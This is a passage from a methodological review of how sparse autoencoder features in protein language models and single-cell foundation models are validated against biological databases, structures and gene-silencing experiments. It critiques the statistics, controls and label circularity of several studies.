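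Setlur and colleagues also work at the level of single amino acids, but they test only whether a feature overlaps an InterPro label more than chance would predict. They shuffled each feature's active positions within every protein 100 times and corrected for the number of features tested. By this standard, 61% of the features in layer 4 of the small ESM-2 overlap an InterPro label. *InterPLM*, which used a cut-off of 0.5, labelled fewer than 20% of features across layers. The two figures are compatible because an overlap can be statistically significant but too weak to give the feature a name.

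Their shuffling may also underestimate how much overlap occurs by chance. Many features fire on runs of adjacent amino acids, and a run that lands inside a domain by luck overlaps it at many positions. Shuffling positions one by one breaks up these runs. Shifting each protein's whole activation pattern along the sequence would preserve them and give a stricter test.

The median F1 after shuffling was about 0.5 for whole-protein labels, far higher than for labels on single amino acids. An F1 of 0.7 for a whole protein is therefore less impressive than it sounds, although the result does not apply directly to the work of Adams and colleagues, who used other proteins and a different model.

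### Real instances without a label

Some apparent false positives result from gaps in the database. Simon and Zou found one protein whose Nudix box, a motif that binds metal ions in certain enzymes, was listed in InterPro but not labelled in Swiss-Prot. Their feature activates on a single conserved amino acid in this motif, and every other protein that activated it strongly had the Swiss-Prot label.

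Another feature activates on a span of about 80 amino acids in peptidase S1 domains, which belong to enzymes that cut other proteins. It also activated in a protein without the Swiss-Prot label, and InterPro again confirmed the domain. In both cases, InterPro confirms that the motif or domain is somewhere in the protein, and where the feature activates suggests its exact location.

A third, less certain case is a feature Simon and Zou found that fires near the sites where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound. Most of the proteins it responds to have no labelled binding sites, so the researchers proposed sites by analogy with a protein that has them. They note that these proposals still need validation.

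Missing labels affect a feature's score. For example, a feature might fire at 100 sites, 90 of which are real instances of a motif. There are 120 real instances in all, but the database lists only 80, including 60 of the 90 that the feature found.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured against the database | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/80 = 0.75 | 0.67 |
| True | 90/100 = 0.90 | 90/120 = 0.75 | 0.82 |

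The database lists two thirds of the real instances the feature finds and two thirds of those it misses, so recall is the same in both rows and only precision falls. Even a perfect feature could not get an F1 above 0.80 against this database.

Missing labels can also make a feature look better than it is. Suppose a motif has 120 instances, and the database lists the 80 typical ones but misses the 40 unusual ones. A feature finds 78 of the typical instances and two of the unusual ones, with ten false alarms. Its measured F1 is 0.92, but its true F1 is 0.76. This could easily happen, because unusual versions of a motif are harder for both curators and models to recognise.

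It is therefore risky to assume that better labels would always raise a score. The way researchers look for missing labels can encourage this assumption. They have a reason to consult a second database when a feature fires without a label, and they may find that the feature was right, but they have no similar reason to check when both the feature and the label are absent.

Suppose researchers recheck the 40 apparent false positives in the table's example and correctly add 30 of them to the database. Precision rises to its true value of 0.90. The database now lists 110 instances, of which the feature detected 90, so recall rises to 0.82 and F1 to 0.86. This F1 is higher than the true value of 0.82 because ten real instances that the feature missed remain unlabelled.

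Rechecking can also go wrong if the second database has false entries. A few of the 40 apparent errors will then match false entries by chance and seem correct, while wrong labels among the 60 apparent successes are not rechecked.

A fair check would draw random samples from all four groups of sites: those with both the feature and the label, only the feature, only the label, and neither. Experts would judge each site without knowing its group. To compare autoencoder features with neurons fairly, they would also need to check the neurons' apparent errors in the same way. Simon and Zou present their cases as examples and do not correct their scores for them, so this bias does not affect their counts. But we cannot estimate from these examples what share of all false positives are really missing labels.

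Adding more databases leaves fewer gaps in the annotations. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, matched features against more than 20 sources of annotation. More sources also give each feature more labels to match by chance, so the threshold for a match needs to rise.

Some concepts are missing from every source. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short motifs in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) contained only about 350 curated motifs as of 2025, because identifying a motif by experiment takes a lot of work.

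### Labels inferred from similar sequences

Some sites labelled by expert curators have never been tested in the laboratory. Swiss-Prot's curators use experimental results where they exist, but they also transfer labels from well-studied proteins to similar ones and usually identify domains by comparing a sequence with a profile of the domain's family. InterPro relies on such comparisons throughout, labelling a protein if its sequence fits a model of a known family, domain or site.

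This makes the labels partly circular as a test of ESM-2. Neither ESM-2 nor the autoencoder in *InterPLM* was trained on the labels, but ESM-2 learned to predict hidden amino acids from millions of natural sequences. Amino acids that evolution has conserved are the easiest to predict, and a family profile also records which ones are conserved. The feature and the label can therefore agree because both reflect conservation, even where conservation is a poor guide to what the protein does.

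Some proteins resemble an enzyme but have lost its activity. A label transferred by similarity could be wrong for such a protein, and a feature that responded to the same resemblance would be wrong too. Scoring the feature against that label would count the shared error as a true positive.

A label based on sequence similarity is a suitable reference for the claim that a feature recognises the sequences of a protein family, but a claim that the feature represents a chemical function should be checked against labels from experiments. UniProt records the evidence behind its annotations, so researchers could score features separately on the labels with direct experimental support. The methods section of *InterPLM* does not mention doing this, so we do not know how much its scores would change.

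Reviewers on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, asked whether BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences, would already have suggested the missing Nudix label. If so, the feature is still correct, but biologists could have learned the same thing from a much simpler tool. A direct test would be to give BLAST the same proteins with the labels hidden and see which missing labels it recovers.

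Simon and Zou split their proteins into two halves at random, so close relatives can end up in both. This does less harm than it would with a large supervised model, because they use the first half only to choose features and thresholds, but it can still make a narrow feature look general. Suppose 40 of 45 proteins with some domain are near copies of one another, and a feature detects only those 40. Its recall is 0.89. If we keep just one of the 40 along with the other five, recall drops to one in six, or 0.17.

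Bulloni and colleagues discuss a similar problem in programs that predict whether mutations are harmful, which can do well in tests by recognising genes from their training data. They recommend grouping proteins by similarity and keeping each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. Adams and colleagues and Setlur and colleagues both grouped Swiss-Prot proteins at 30% sequence identity, which removes most near copies.

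### Annotations that also guide training

In *ProtSAE* (2025), Liu, Lei and colleagues use annotations to train the autoencoder itself. To keep features from mixing several concepts, they guide training with labels and knowledge about protein domains, and force certain activations. With an ordinary autoencoder, researchers use the labels only after training, to interpret its features.

Guidance of this kind may well produce more useful features, but it changes what a good score means, as it did for the prostate features of Zafeiriou and colleagues. If an unguided feature matches a label, that is evidence that the model's embeddings already contained a direction for the concept. A guided feature may instead match because training assembled it from information spread across the embedding, as a probe does. The right baseline is therefore a supervised probe trained on the same labels, because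 an ordinary autoencoder is too easy to beat on this test.

Testing on new proteins shows that guided features have not merely memorised their examples, but it does not correct for errors shared by the training and test labels. Suppose a motif has 120 real instances, 40 in a subfamily that the database never labels. The table compares an unguided feature that finds all 120 with a guided one that has learned to exclude the unlabelled subfamily.

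| | Measured F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided feature, fires on all 120 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Guided feature, fires only on the 80 labelled | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The worse feature gets the perfect score, but it would never reveal a missing label in that subfamily because it does not activate there.

Laboratory measurements can be used instead of database labels to judge both guided and unguided features. Adams and colleagues trained probes on autoencoder features to predict the melting temperatures of proteins, which are measured rather than inferred from database labels. In some layers, the most influential features detected particular amino acids, such as glutamine. A high score against family labels would not have revealed that the predictions relied on such simple features.

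*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* uses deep mutational scanning, in which researchers make many mutated versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. The study matched features to annotations such as "ATP binding site", then counted the positions at which each mutation lowered a matched feature's activation. The more positions a mutation affected, the more function the protein lost in the laboratory. A damaging mutation might disturb many features at once, so a useful control is to count the same drops in features that match no annotation. If those drops predicted the damage equally well, the biological labels would add nothing to the prediction.

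## Protein features that match no database entry

Fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found in ESM-2 match a Swiss-Prot concept. The rest may respond to uncatalogued biology, to known biology that Swiss-Prot records only as free text, or to no coherent pattern.

A missing label is weak evidence of a discovery. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a protein language model to search for new proteins in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers cannot assign a function to roughly half of the genes in a phage genome, but most of the proteins in Goodfire's search were not new; standard annotation had missed them.

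Experts can study unlabelled features one at a time. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, which looked for features linked to heat resistance in small antibody fragments, relied heavily on such manual analysis. With 10,240 features per layer, researchers need a faster method and descriptions that yield testable predictions.

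### Descriptions written by a language model

Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic released in 2024, to describe 1,200 randomly chosen features. For each feature, they gave Claude a table of about 40 proteins with their Swiss-Prot records, the feature's peak activation in each protein, and the positions where it was active. Claude then wrote a detailed description and a one-sentence summary.

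Claude then received the description and the records of new proteins, without their activations, and predicted the peak activation in each. The median correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.72.

Claude both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, but the researchers compared those predictions with measured activations, so a description that merely sounded plausible would not score well. Claude may still interpret its own vague wording better than a biologist would. Having another model or a person make the predictions would test this.

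The database records are a bigger problem because Claude saw them in both steps, and they include each protein's name, family, sequence and function. Once a description mentions Nudix enzymes, predicting the activation takes little more than finding the word "Nudix" in a record. The description of the Nudix feature reached a correlation of 0.98.

A feature that matches none of the Swiss-Prot concepts Simon and Zou used can still match something else in Swiss-Prot. Claude's input included 20 fields that they had not used for concept matching, including protein families, DNA-binding regions and free-text summaries of function. A good score shows that a feature's activation follows something in these records or in the sequence, but not that the feature represents something new.

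The choice of test proteins also makes 0.72 less impressive. A typical test set had ten random proteins with no activation, two from each of the nine lower activation ranges, and ten from the highest range. If every active protein is at the middle of its range, crude yes-or-no predictions would score as follows.

| What the prediction separates | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The 10 inactive proteins from the 28 active ones | 0.71 |
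| The 10 most active proteins from the other 28 | 0.75 |
| Proteins above half the maximum activation from those below | 0.92 |

A description could thus reach about the median score by identifying which proteins activate the feature, without predicting how strongly. Many of the inactive proteins would have been easy to rule out because they were chosen at random. Using inactive proteins from the same family as the active ones would make the test harder.

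As a further control, researchers could swap the descriptions of similar features, such as two that fire in kinases, and see whether the predictions get worse. They could also withhold the records and give Claude only the description and the amino acid sequences.

Even with these controls, the score would not reflect where in a protein the feature fires. One feature matches the barrel of TonB-dependent receptors with an F1 of 0.998, but Claude's summary places its activation on the loops outside the cell that bind the receptor's cargo. Claude's score of 0.73 would be the same even if the loops were the wrong location, because it depends only on the peak activation in each protein.

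Simon and Zou also left out any feature for which they could not find at least 20 proteins that strongly activated it. They needed that many examples, but the cutoff excluded rare patterns, which databases are especially likely to miss.

### Why description accuracy and database match barely correlate

Across the tested features, the accuracy of Claude's description correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou suggest that Claude can describe many features whether or not they fit a database category.

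This is a reasonable conclusion if "describe" means predicting peak activation. If descriptions worked only for features with a good database match, the correlation should have been much higher. But the two scores measure different things, which would weaken the correlation even if both were excellent. F1 depends on which amino acids a feature marks and ignores differences in activation above the threshold, while Claude's description score depends on those differences and ignores position. The TonB feature, for example, has a nearly perfect F1 but a description score close to the median.

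Noise weakens the link a little more. With 38 test proteins, a correlation of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.08.

### Descriptions that are hard to refute

Machine-written descriptions now cover features of far larger models. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* includes an AI agent's descriptions of about 16,000 features of ESMC 6B, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. The model card gives no accuracy figure for these descriptions.

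Some of these descriptions are easy to test. *ESMC SAE Features*, the dataset that contains them, describes one feature as having sharp peaks at every seventh amino acid in coiled coils, which are helices wound around one another. Peaks at every fifth amino acid would contradict this description.

Another feature's description covers collagen repeats, membrane-spanning helices, and stretches rich in proline or glycine. The feature is active in about 50.7 million proteins, roughly a quarter of the collection that Biohub searched. The description may be accurate, since a feature can be polysemantic, but so many proteins fit it that finding another example is weak evidence. A better test would count how many proteins fit the description but do not activate the feature.

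### Regions that share a structure

A feature might fire on parts of proteins that have similar three-dimensional shapes, even if no database has an entry for that shape. Silberg and colleagues tested for this by aligning the regions where a feature fires in different proteins. They combined the alignments with database matching and language-model descriptions.

According to Setlur and colleagues, the method compares neighbourhoods of 100 amino acids by their root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). One region is rotated and shifted to fit the other as closely as possible. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are then the positions of the $n$ matched points, the deviation is

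$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - y_i \rVert^2}$$

A small value means the regions have nearly the same shape. Unlike Claude's predictions, this comparison does not depend on what anyone has written about the proteins.

Regions where a feature fires can align well for reasons that have little to do with the feature. Closely related proteins have similar structures almost everywhere, so any two corresponding regions would align. A neighbourhood of 100 amino acids can also contain most of a domain, and two such neighbourhoods may align even if the feature fires at different points within them. A control is to align neighbourhoods around random positions in the same proteins, preferably distant relatives, and check that the neighbourhoods where the feature fires align better.

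Silberg and colleagues used their pipeline to find at least 491 missing topology labels in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure. A topology label groups domains with the same overall fold, so structural alignment tests it fairly directly. Alignment would be weaker evidence for a missing function label, because proteins with the same fold can have different functions. To estimate how reliable the proposed labels are, experts would also have to count how many they reject.

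The pipeline's most demanding test used metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from DNA collected in places such as soil or seawater. Many belong to organisms that nobody has studied in the laboratory, so these proteins have no names or function summaries. Of 10,240 features, 615 (6%) fired on consistently similar structures in unannotated metagenomic proteins. The researchers used these features to match at least 8,077 metagenomic proteins to characterised ones.

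The other 94% may still be meaningful. Some may rarely fire in metagenomic proteins, and others may respond to patterns without a fixed shape. *ESMC SAE Features* assigns four of its first 12 features to the category "Disorder", which covers flexible stretches of protein that do not fold into one structure. Structural alignment could not confirm such a feature even if its description were correct.

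### Predicting where a feature fires from local geometry

Setlur and colleagues worked at a finer scale, testing whether the shape of the protein chain around an amino acid predicts whether a feature fires there. They represented the chain by its alpha carbons, one atom per amino acid, and described a window of 21 amino acids around each position with 44 numbers.

Curvature is one of the main descriptors. If $c_i$ is the position of the $i$th alpha carbon, the local direction of the chain and its curvature are

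$$T_i = \frac{c_{i+1} - c_{i-1}}{\lVert c_{i+1} - c_{i-1} \rVert} \qquad \kappa_i = \lVert T_{i-1} \times T_i \rVert$$

The curvature is zero where the chain is straight and increases as it bends. Other descriptors measure how the chain twists, how flat the window is, and how far apart the window's ends are relative to its length. Contact descriptors count amino acids outside the window that lie within 8 or 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), which indicates how tightly the protein packs around that point.

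For each feature, the researchers trained a classifier of 80 small decision trees on the proteins that activated the feature most. The classifier had to pick out the amino acids with the strongest activation, roughly the top fifth of all non-zero values. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which Histoscope also uses for diagnostic classes.

This test complements Claude's predictions. It measures how well a description predicts position within a protein, but only in proteins where the feature fires strongly.

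### The shuffling test and what it found

Setlur and colleagues tested these scores against chance by shuffling the active positions, as they did for InterPro labels. The $p$-value reflects how often a shuffled version scored at least as well as the real one.

With 10,240 features, about 500 would fall below $p = 0.05$ by luck even if none had any connection with geometry. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features called significant. It sorts the $m$ $p$-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

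$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}$$

The features with the $k$ smallest $p$-values count as significant. About 9,500 features passed in layer 4, so we should expect up to about 475 false positives.

The table shows the share of features with a significant result for three kinds of description, and how well geometry predicted the activations on 10,000 held-out proteins.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
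|---|---|---|---|
| Significant: local geometry | 84% | 93% | 94% |
| Significant: InterPro label at that position | 42% | 61% | 68% |
| Significant: position along the chain | 62% | 79% | 71% |
| AUPRC above 0.3, among features significant for geometry | 4.9% | 18.3% | 8.1% |
| AUPRC above 0.6, among features significant for geometry | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.6% |

Geometry covers more features than any other method tested. A larger version of ESM-2, with 35 million parameters, gave a similar figure of 93% in its middle layer.

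The comparison could unfairly favour the real data, because the researchers trained the classifier once on the real positions and kept its predictions fixed. They checked this in layer 4 by training a new classifier after every shuffle, and the number of significant features fell by only about 0.3%. But this check still shuffles amino acids one by one, which breaks up runs of active neighbours, as in the InterPro test. The problem may be worse here, because neighbouring windows share 20 of their 21 amino acids, so their descriptors are very similar.

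### Significance is not predictive strength

A significant result means that geometry predicts the activations better than shuffled data would suggest. It does not mean that geometry predicts them well.

Suppose a feature is active at 1,000 of 100,000 amino acids, and a classifier trained to predict where it is active marks 10,000, including 500 of the active ones. Marking 10,000 at random would find only about 100 active ones, so the classifier's result is very unlikely to be due to chance. But its rule is still a poor description of the feature, because it misses half of the active amino acids and 95% of the ones it marks are inactive.

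A typical feature in this study fires on about 1% of a protein's amino acids, so random guessing gives an AUPRC of about 0.01. A score of 0.1 would be ten times better than guessing but still poor. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this and focus on features that score above 0.3. In layer 4, about 17% of features meet this threshold, and only about 6% score above 0.6.

The researchers also tested 22 simple rules about position along the protein chain, such as "among the last 20 amino acids" or "in the middle third", and 79% of the features in layer 4 were significantly associated with at least one of them. Few biologists would conclude that all of those features represent a position in the chain.

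Much of the gap between the 84% to 94% for geometry and Simon and Zou's figure of under 20% also arises because the geometry figures include every significant result, while Simon and Zou required an F1 above 0.5.

### How far the result is about geometry

Five of the 44 descriptors measure amino-acid composition instead of shape. They record the share of the window that is hydrophobic, charged, polar, aromatic, or made up of glycine and proline. A feature that responded only to hydrophobic amino acids might therefore get a significant "geometric" description.

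Setlur and colleagues found that nearly all the descriptors that mattered most for layer 4 features with an AUPRC above 0.3 were measures of shape. Composition is therefore unlikely to explain the best results, but this finding doesn't show what explains the many weaker ones. Training separate classifiers on the five composition descriptors and on the other 39 would answer this. Shape would still be partly a stand-in for sequence, because some amino acids are more common in helices and others in sheets.

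The structures are predictions by AlphaFold, which infers a protein's structure from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins. AlphaFold and ESM-2 both learned from evolutionary patterns in protein sequences. If both wrongly associated one kind of sequence with helices, an ESM-2 feature could match a predicted helix that does not exist. Setlur and colleagues raise this potential circularity.

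Repeating the analysis with experimental structures for seven proteins changed the AUPRC by no more than about 0.03 for each. This is reassuring, but in five of the seven the predicted and experimental structures differed by less than half an ångström, so the comparison could hardly have shown how a serious AlphaFold error would affect the result. Proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts poorly would provide a better test.

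### Finer descriptions and new proteins

Geometry can help distinguish features that share a database label. Setlur and colleagues describe four features that share the InterPro label for an ATP-binding domain found in histidine kinases and HSP90 family proteins. Two activate on different parts of one helix-rich region, a third on the links between that region and the next, and the fourth on the next region. The geometry classifiers for all four had an AUPRC above 0.65.

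To look for such cases automatically, the researchers compared how much each classifier relied on each descriptor. They counted two features as distinguishable if the cosine similarity of these importance profiles was below 0.5 (identical profiles have a similarity of 1). In layer 4, features met this criterion for 78% of 578 shared labels. Some of these differences may come from the training of the classifiers, since closely related descriptors can often replace each other. Training two classifiers for the same feature on different proteins would show how similar the profiles are when there is no real difference.

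The classifiers also worked for some features on metagenomic proteins. Of the 10,240 features in layer 4, 376 had a median AUPRC above 0.5 on the metagenomic proteins that activated them. One feature, which fired on two sheet-like stretches joined by a turn, had an AUPRC of 0.62 on Swiss-Prot proteins and averaged 0.73 across six metagenomic families.

These 376 features are 3.7% of the total, similar to the 6% that Silberg and colleagues found by structural alignment. The two criteria differ, but both suggest that strong structural descriptions hold on unfamiliar proteins for only hundreds of features. AlphaFold is less confident about metagenomic proteins, which may hide some real matches.

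### Changing the model's predicted contacts

A feature can fire on a particular shape without affecting what the model predicts. Setlur and colleagues therefore switched off layer 4 features and measured the effect on ESM-2's contact map, which gives the probability that each pair of amino acids lies close together in the folded protein.

They first reduced one feature in 11 steps, from full activation to none, in the 20 proteins that activated it most. The best geometric predictor of this feature was the average distance along the chain between amino acids that touch. This average changed steadily in the predicted contact maps as the feature weakened. But the paper is inconsistent about whether contacts increased or decreased. The main text reports fewer contacts between amino acids 13 to 48 positions apart, while a figure caption reports more at 25 to 48 positions.

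They then switched off 200 features across 947 proteins. In many cases, the descriptor most closely tied to the feature changed more than it did when they switched off a control feature that fires about as rarely. This is evidence of faithfulness as well as biological match, because it connects the features with the model's output. But, as in the test of the prostate features, the controls may fire less strongly, so part of the difference may arise because switching off the studied features removes more signal. Controls that fire equally strongly in the same proteins would rule this out.

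The small ESM-2 model does not produce full protein structures, so the experiment could only measure changes in contacts.

### What would show a description to be wrong

The three kinds of description make different predictions, so different observations would count against them.

| Description | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model text | Which proteins activate the feature | Proteins that fit the text do not activate the feature, or proteins that do not fit it do |
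| Shared structure | The regions where the feature fires have the same shape | The regions align no better than random regions of the same proteins |
| Local geometry | Where the feature fires within a protein | The classifier fails on new proteins or on accurate experimental structures |

Text descriptions are the easiest to read but the hardest to refute, because a vague one can fit almost any result. Researchers can make a description more testable by specifying the position as well as the protein, and by fixing the wording before they look at new examples.

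A failed alignment is evidence that the protein regions activating a feature don't share a shape, but the feature could still respond to a flexible region or a short chemical pattern.

A geometry classifier makes a prediction for every amino acid, so it has many chances to fail, but training it only on proteins that activate the feature can hide an important error. Suppose a feature fires on one helix in a single family of enzymes, and those proteins contain no other helix. The classifier could learn to recognise helices in general and still get an excellent score. Running it on proteins that do not activate the feature would expose the mistake, because it would mark thousands of helices in them.

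## Pathway databases and gene silencing in single-cell models

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the transcripts in individual cells. Foundation models trained on this data learn to predict some of a cell's genes from the others. The post *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* argues that these models are especially good for testing interpretability methods, because molecular biology provides a ground truth that language lacks.

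Kendiukhov's autoencoder study of Geneformer and scGPT used pathway databases and gene-silencing experiments as references, and the two give opposite impressions of the same features.

Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes ordered by expression, while scGPT receives each gene with its expression value. Both produce an embedding for every gene in every cell. Kendiukhov trained one TopK autoencoder on the embeddings from each layer of both models, so each feature activates on particular genes. The 18 Geneformer autoencoders have 4,608 features each and were trained on embeddings from 2,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line. The 12 scGPT autoencoders have 2,048 features each and were trained on embeddings from 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells.

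### How a feature gets a pathway label

For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and compared them with gene sets from five databases, using a one-sided Fisher's exact test, the standard test for enrichment. Gene Ontology groups genes by biological process, KEGG and Reactome list pathways, STRING lists proteins that interact, and TRRUST lists transcription factors (proteins that control other genes) with their target genes.

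Suppose there are only 20 genes, five of them in a pathway, and a feature's list contains four genes, three of them from the pathway. Then

$$p = \frac{\binom{5}{3}\binom{15}{1} + \binom{5}{4}\binom{15}{0}}{\binom{20}{4}} = \frac{150 + 5}{4845} \approx 0.032$$

If we tested only this pathway, the match would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But if we test the list against ten pathways and this is the only overlap, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires a $p$ of at most 0.05/10, or 0.005, so the match fails. If all four genes were in the pathway, $p$ would be about 0.001 and the match would pass.

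A feature counts as annotated if at least one gene set passes. By this rule, 43,241 of 82,525 Geneformer features (52.4%) and 7,595 of 24,527 scGPT features (31.0%) are annotated. The rate ranges from 45% to 59% across Geneformer's layers and from 29% to 34% across scGPT's.

The difference between the models is hard to interpret because their autoencoders were trained on different cells. Kendiukhov suggests that how scGPT encodes expression may spread information more evenly over its features, but a leukaemia cell line and a mixture of healthy tissues would also produce different gene lists. The match rate also depends on the reference used. In layer 7 of scGPT, 32% of features match a gene set, but 99% are associated with at least one cell type.

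### What the annotation rate leaves open

Annotated Geneformer features have about eight matches each because many gene sets overlap. Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome account for 98% of the matches and TRRUST for less than 1%, partly because it has fewer sets to match. The annotation rate is therefore mostly evidence about which genes work together rather than which genes control others.

A model can learn which genes are expressed together without learning which genes control others. If a transcription factor switches on genes B and C, their expression rises and falls together, and a model can use B to predict C. A feature that activates on both genes may match a pathway perfectly. But silencing B would leave C unchanged, because B does not control it.

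Chance alone cannot explain a rate of 52%. If every gene list were random and the correction were applied to each feature separately, at most about 5% of features would get a label. But a feature's top genes could be unusual for reasons unrelated to pathways, such as high expression.

Suppose that 80 of 20,000 genes code for ribosomal proteins, and that all 80 are among the 1,000 most highly expressed. A random draw of 20 genes from those 1,000 has about a 7% chance of containing four or more ribosomal genes. But if the test uses all 20,000 genes as the background, an overlap of four has a $p$-value of about one in a million, which would remain significant after correction for testing thousands of gene sets. A feature that responded only to high expression could get the label "ribosome" this way.

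Using only the genes that K562 cells express as the background would remove some of this bias, but Kendiukhov does not name the background in the study's methods. Researchers could measure the remaining bias by drawing random gene lists with the same expression levels as each feature's top genes and counting how many lists get an annotation. Kendiukhov reports no such control, and no comparison with random gene lists, raw embedding dimensions or a model with shuffled weights.

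The study compared the features with the 50 directions along which each layer's embeddings vary most. Only 189 features closely matched one of these directions, and 14% of those had an annotation, compared with 52% of the others. This suggests that features do not get annotations automatically, but 189 unusual features are a poor substitute for a matched control.

Kendiukhov also checked whether the unannotated features were noise. Between 95% and 98.5% of them belong to groups that include annotated features and whose members tend to be active together. But each layer has only 6 to 12 such groups, which cover at least 96% of all features, so nearly any feature would pass this check, as Kendiukhov acknowledges.

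### Silencing transcription factors

CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) lowers the activity of one chosen gene in a living cell. Kendiukhov took K562 cells from a public CRISPRi dataset, with 20 cells for each of 100 silenced genes. Of these genes, 48 were transcription factors with targets listed in TRRUST. The test had three steps:

1. Run the silenced cells through Geneformer and the layer 11 autoencoder.
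2. Compare each feature's activations with those at 100,000 gene positions in control cells. A feature responds if the difference is significant after correction and its effect size is above 0.5 in either direction.
3. For each transcription factor, test whether the top genes of the responding features include more of its TRRUST targets than chance would predict.

Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, with an average of 2.54 responding features per gene. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6%) passed the third step.

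The figure of 92 may be too high. The thousands of gene positions within a cell are not independent, so small differences between groups of cells can easily be statistically significant. Comparing 20 unsilenced cells with the other controls would show how often such differences pass the effect-size threshold, but the study does not report this comparison.

The three successes are also uncertain. The third step involves roughly 120 tests, since there are 48 factors with about 2.5 responding features each. The methods section includes no mention of a multiple-testing correction for this step, and without one, up to six tests could pass by chance.

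Kendiukhov then trained new autoencoders on an equal mixture of K562 data and data from immune, kidney and lung cells, in case K562 cells had offered too little variety. Five of the 48 factors passed in layer 11, compared with none in layer 0, four in layer 5 and one in layer 17. None of the original three factors was among the five in layer 11, as we would expect if most of the successes were due to chance.

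Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer's representations. But changing the autoencoder's training data can rule out only that data as the cause. The silenced cells, the use of 20-gene lists and the TRRUST targets stayed the same, so any of them could also be responsible.

### Whether missing targets could explain the failures

Kendiukhov notes that TRRUST contains only a fraction of real regulatory relationships. How much this matters depends on the size of the fraction. Suppose each transcription factor has 100 real targets and Geneformer has an excellent feature for each factor, with ten of the factor's targets among the feature's top 20 genes. Suppose also that the feature responds when the factor is silenced, and that the test needs at least two targets listed in TRRUST to succeed.

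| Real targets that TRRUST lists | Chance that a factor passes | Expected passes among 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 64% | 31 |
| 10 of 100 | 26% | 13 |
| 5 of 100 | 8% | 4 |

A result of 3 out of 48 is strong evidence against features this good if TRRUST lists 10% of the targets, but it is about what they would produce if TRRUST lists 5%. Incomplete lists could therefore explain the failures, but only if they are very incomplete or the test has other weaknesses.

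A transcription factor's targets also differ between cell types. TRRUST may list a target that the factor controls in liver cells but not in K562 leukaemia cells, so even a complete record of published targets would be partly wrong for K562.

Researchers could check this with the same dataset by taking the genes whose measured expression changed most after each factor was silenced and testing them for TRRUST targets in the same way. If these genes also passed for only a few factors, the test would be too weak to judge Geneformer. If they passed for 30, the model's features would be missing information that the data contain.

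The embeddings might also contain regulatory information that no single feature isolates. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* looks for this information in whole-gene embeddings, which it averages over 256 cells per tissue for scGPT. Its positive result can therefore hold even if individual autoencoder features fail to isolate that information.

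### Ablation scored with the same annotation

To test whether Geneformer uses its features, Kendiukhov switched off 50 richly annotated features in layer 11, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's output for each gene. A feature's specificity is the size of the average change for genes in its annotated set, divided by the size of the average change for all other genes. The median specificity was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features scored above 2.

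This result is much less independent of the annotation than it seems. A feature gets its label because the genes on which it fires most strongly overlap a gene set. Switching the feature off alters the embeddings of those same genes, so we would expect their outputs to change most even if the model did not represent the biology the label describes.

For example, imagine a cell with 2,000 expressed genes, 100 of them in the annotated pathway. A feature fires on 50 genes, and switching it off changes the output equally for those 50 and for no others. If $k$ of the 50 are in the pathway, the specificity is

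$$\frac{k/100}{(50-k)/1900}$$

With $k = 10$, the specificity is 4.75, although 80% of the feature's activity lies outside the pathway. A specificity of 2.36 needs a $k$ of only about 5.5, and chance alone would give a $k$ of 2.5. This imaginary model doesn't use the pathway, because it computes each gene's output only from that gene's own embedding.

A better control would compare pathway genes with other genes on which the feature fires equally strongly. If switching the feature off affected the pathway genes more, the label would explain something that activation strength does not. Kendiukhov does not report this comparison, or one with randomly chosen gene sets.

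The ratio can also be inflated when increases and decreases among the other genes cancel out in the average, making the denominator tiny. Nor does it measure the size of a feature's effect. The most specific feature, with a ratio of 114.5, lowered the output for its annotated genes by 0.208 and changed the output for the other genes by an average of 0.002. Another feature lowered the output for its annotated genes by 2.799 but has a ratio of only 7.6.

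In scGPT, the median specificity was 0.98 and none of the 50 features exceeded 2. Kendiukhov had not kept the original expression values and gave every gene a value of 1 instead, so this experiment is not a fair test of scGPT. The result would also be consistent with the explanation above, because artificial inputs could make a feature activate on different genes from the ones its label was based on.

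The ablation replaced the original embedding with one rebuilt by the layer 11 autoencoder, which reproduces only 82% of the embedding's variation. If the results were compared with an unedited run, the reconstruction error also affected the measured changes. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this problem by taking the difference between two rebuilt embeddings, one with the feature and one without it.

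That study also chose which features to switch off by how well they were annotated. To see what this misses, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, switched off all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough and counted how many later features each affected. Of the 20 features with the most effects, 8 had no annotation.

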